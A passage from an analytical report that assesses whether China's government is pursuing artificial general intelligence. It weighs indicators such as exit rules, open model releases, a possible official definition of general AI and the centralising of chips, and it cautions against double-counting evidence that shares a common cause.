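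The State Council's wider exit rules, in force since 15 September, are even less specific. They allow the authorities to stop anyone who endangers China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said outsiders would learn how Beijing applied this wide remit only from actual cases. Secrecy has not extended to the models themselves, since anyone could still download Moonshot's near-frontier Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. A state that regarded its best models as steps in a secret programme would presumably have stopped this.

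**A State Council definition of general AI** would be unusual among these indicators because it would change the value of existing evidence. The closest thing to an official explanation is still a 2023 *People's Daily* commentary, which is not binding. If the State Council defined general AI as matching people at most work, a government that did not prioritise AGI would have been less likely to include general AI in a five-year plan, perhaps 30 per cent likely instead of 60. In the worked example, the clause would then have raised the probability of an AGI goal from 25 to 50 per cent, instead of 33. If the definition required only that a system handle several kinds of task, the clause would be almost worthless as evidence of an AGI goal.

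Analysts should be careful about adding the indicators together, because some may share a cause. Fear of depending on the United States, and of losing technology to it, could explain the Chinese chips in the data-centre plan, the travel limits and the possible controls on model weights. Treating each as independent evidence would repeat the error of counting the provinces' copies of the clause separately. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that its verdict might change if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" while also changing their public tone. The resources matter more than the tone, and the strongest evidence of an AGI goal would be an official decision to take chips from paying customers and give them to a laboratory with nothing yet to sell.
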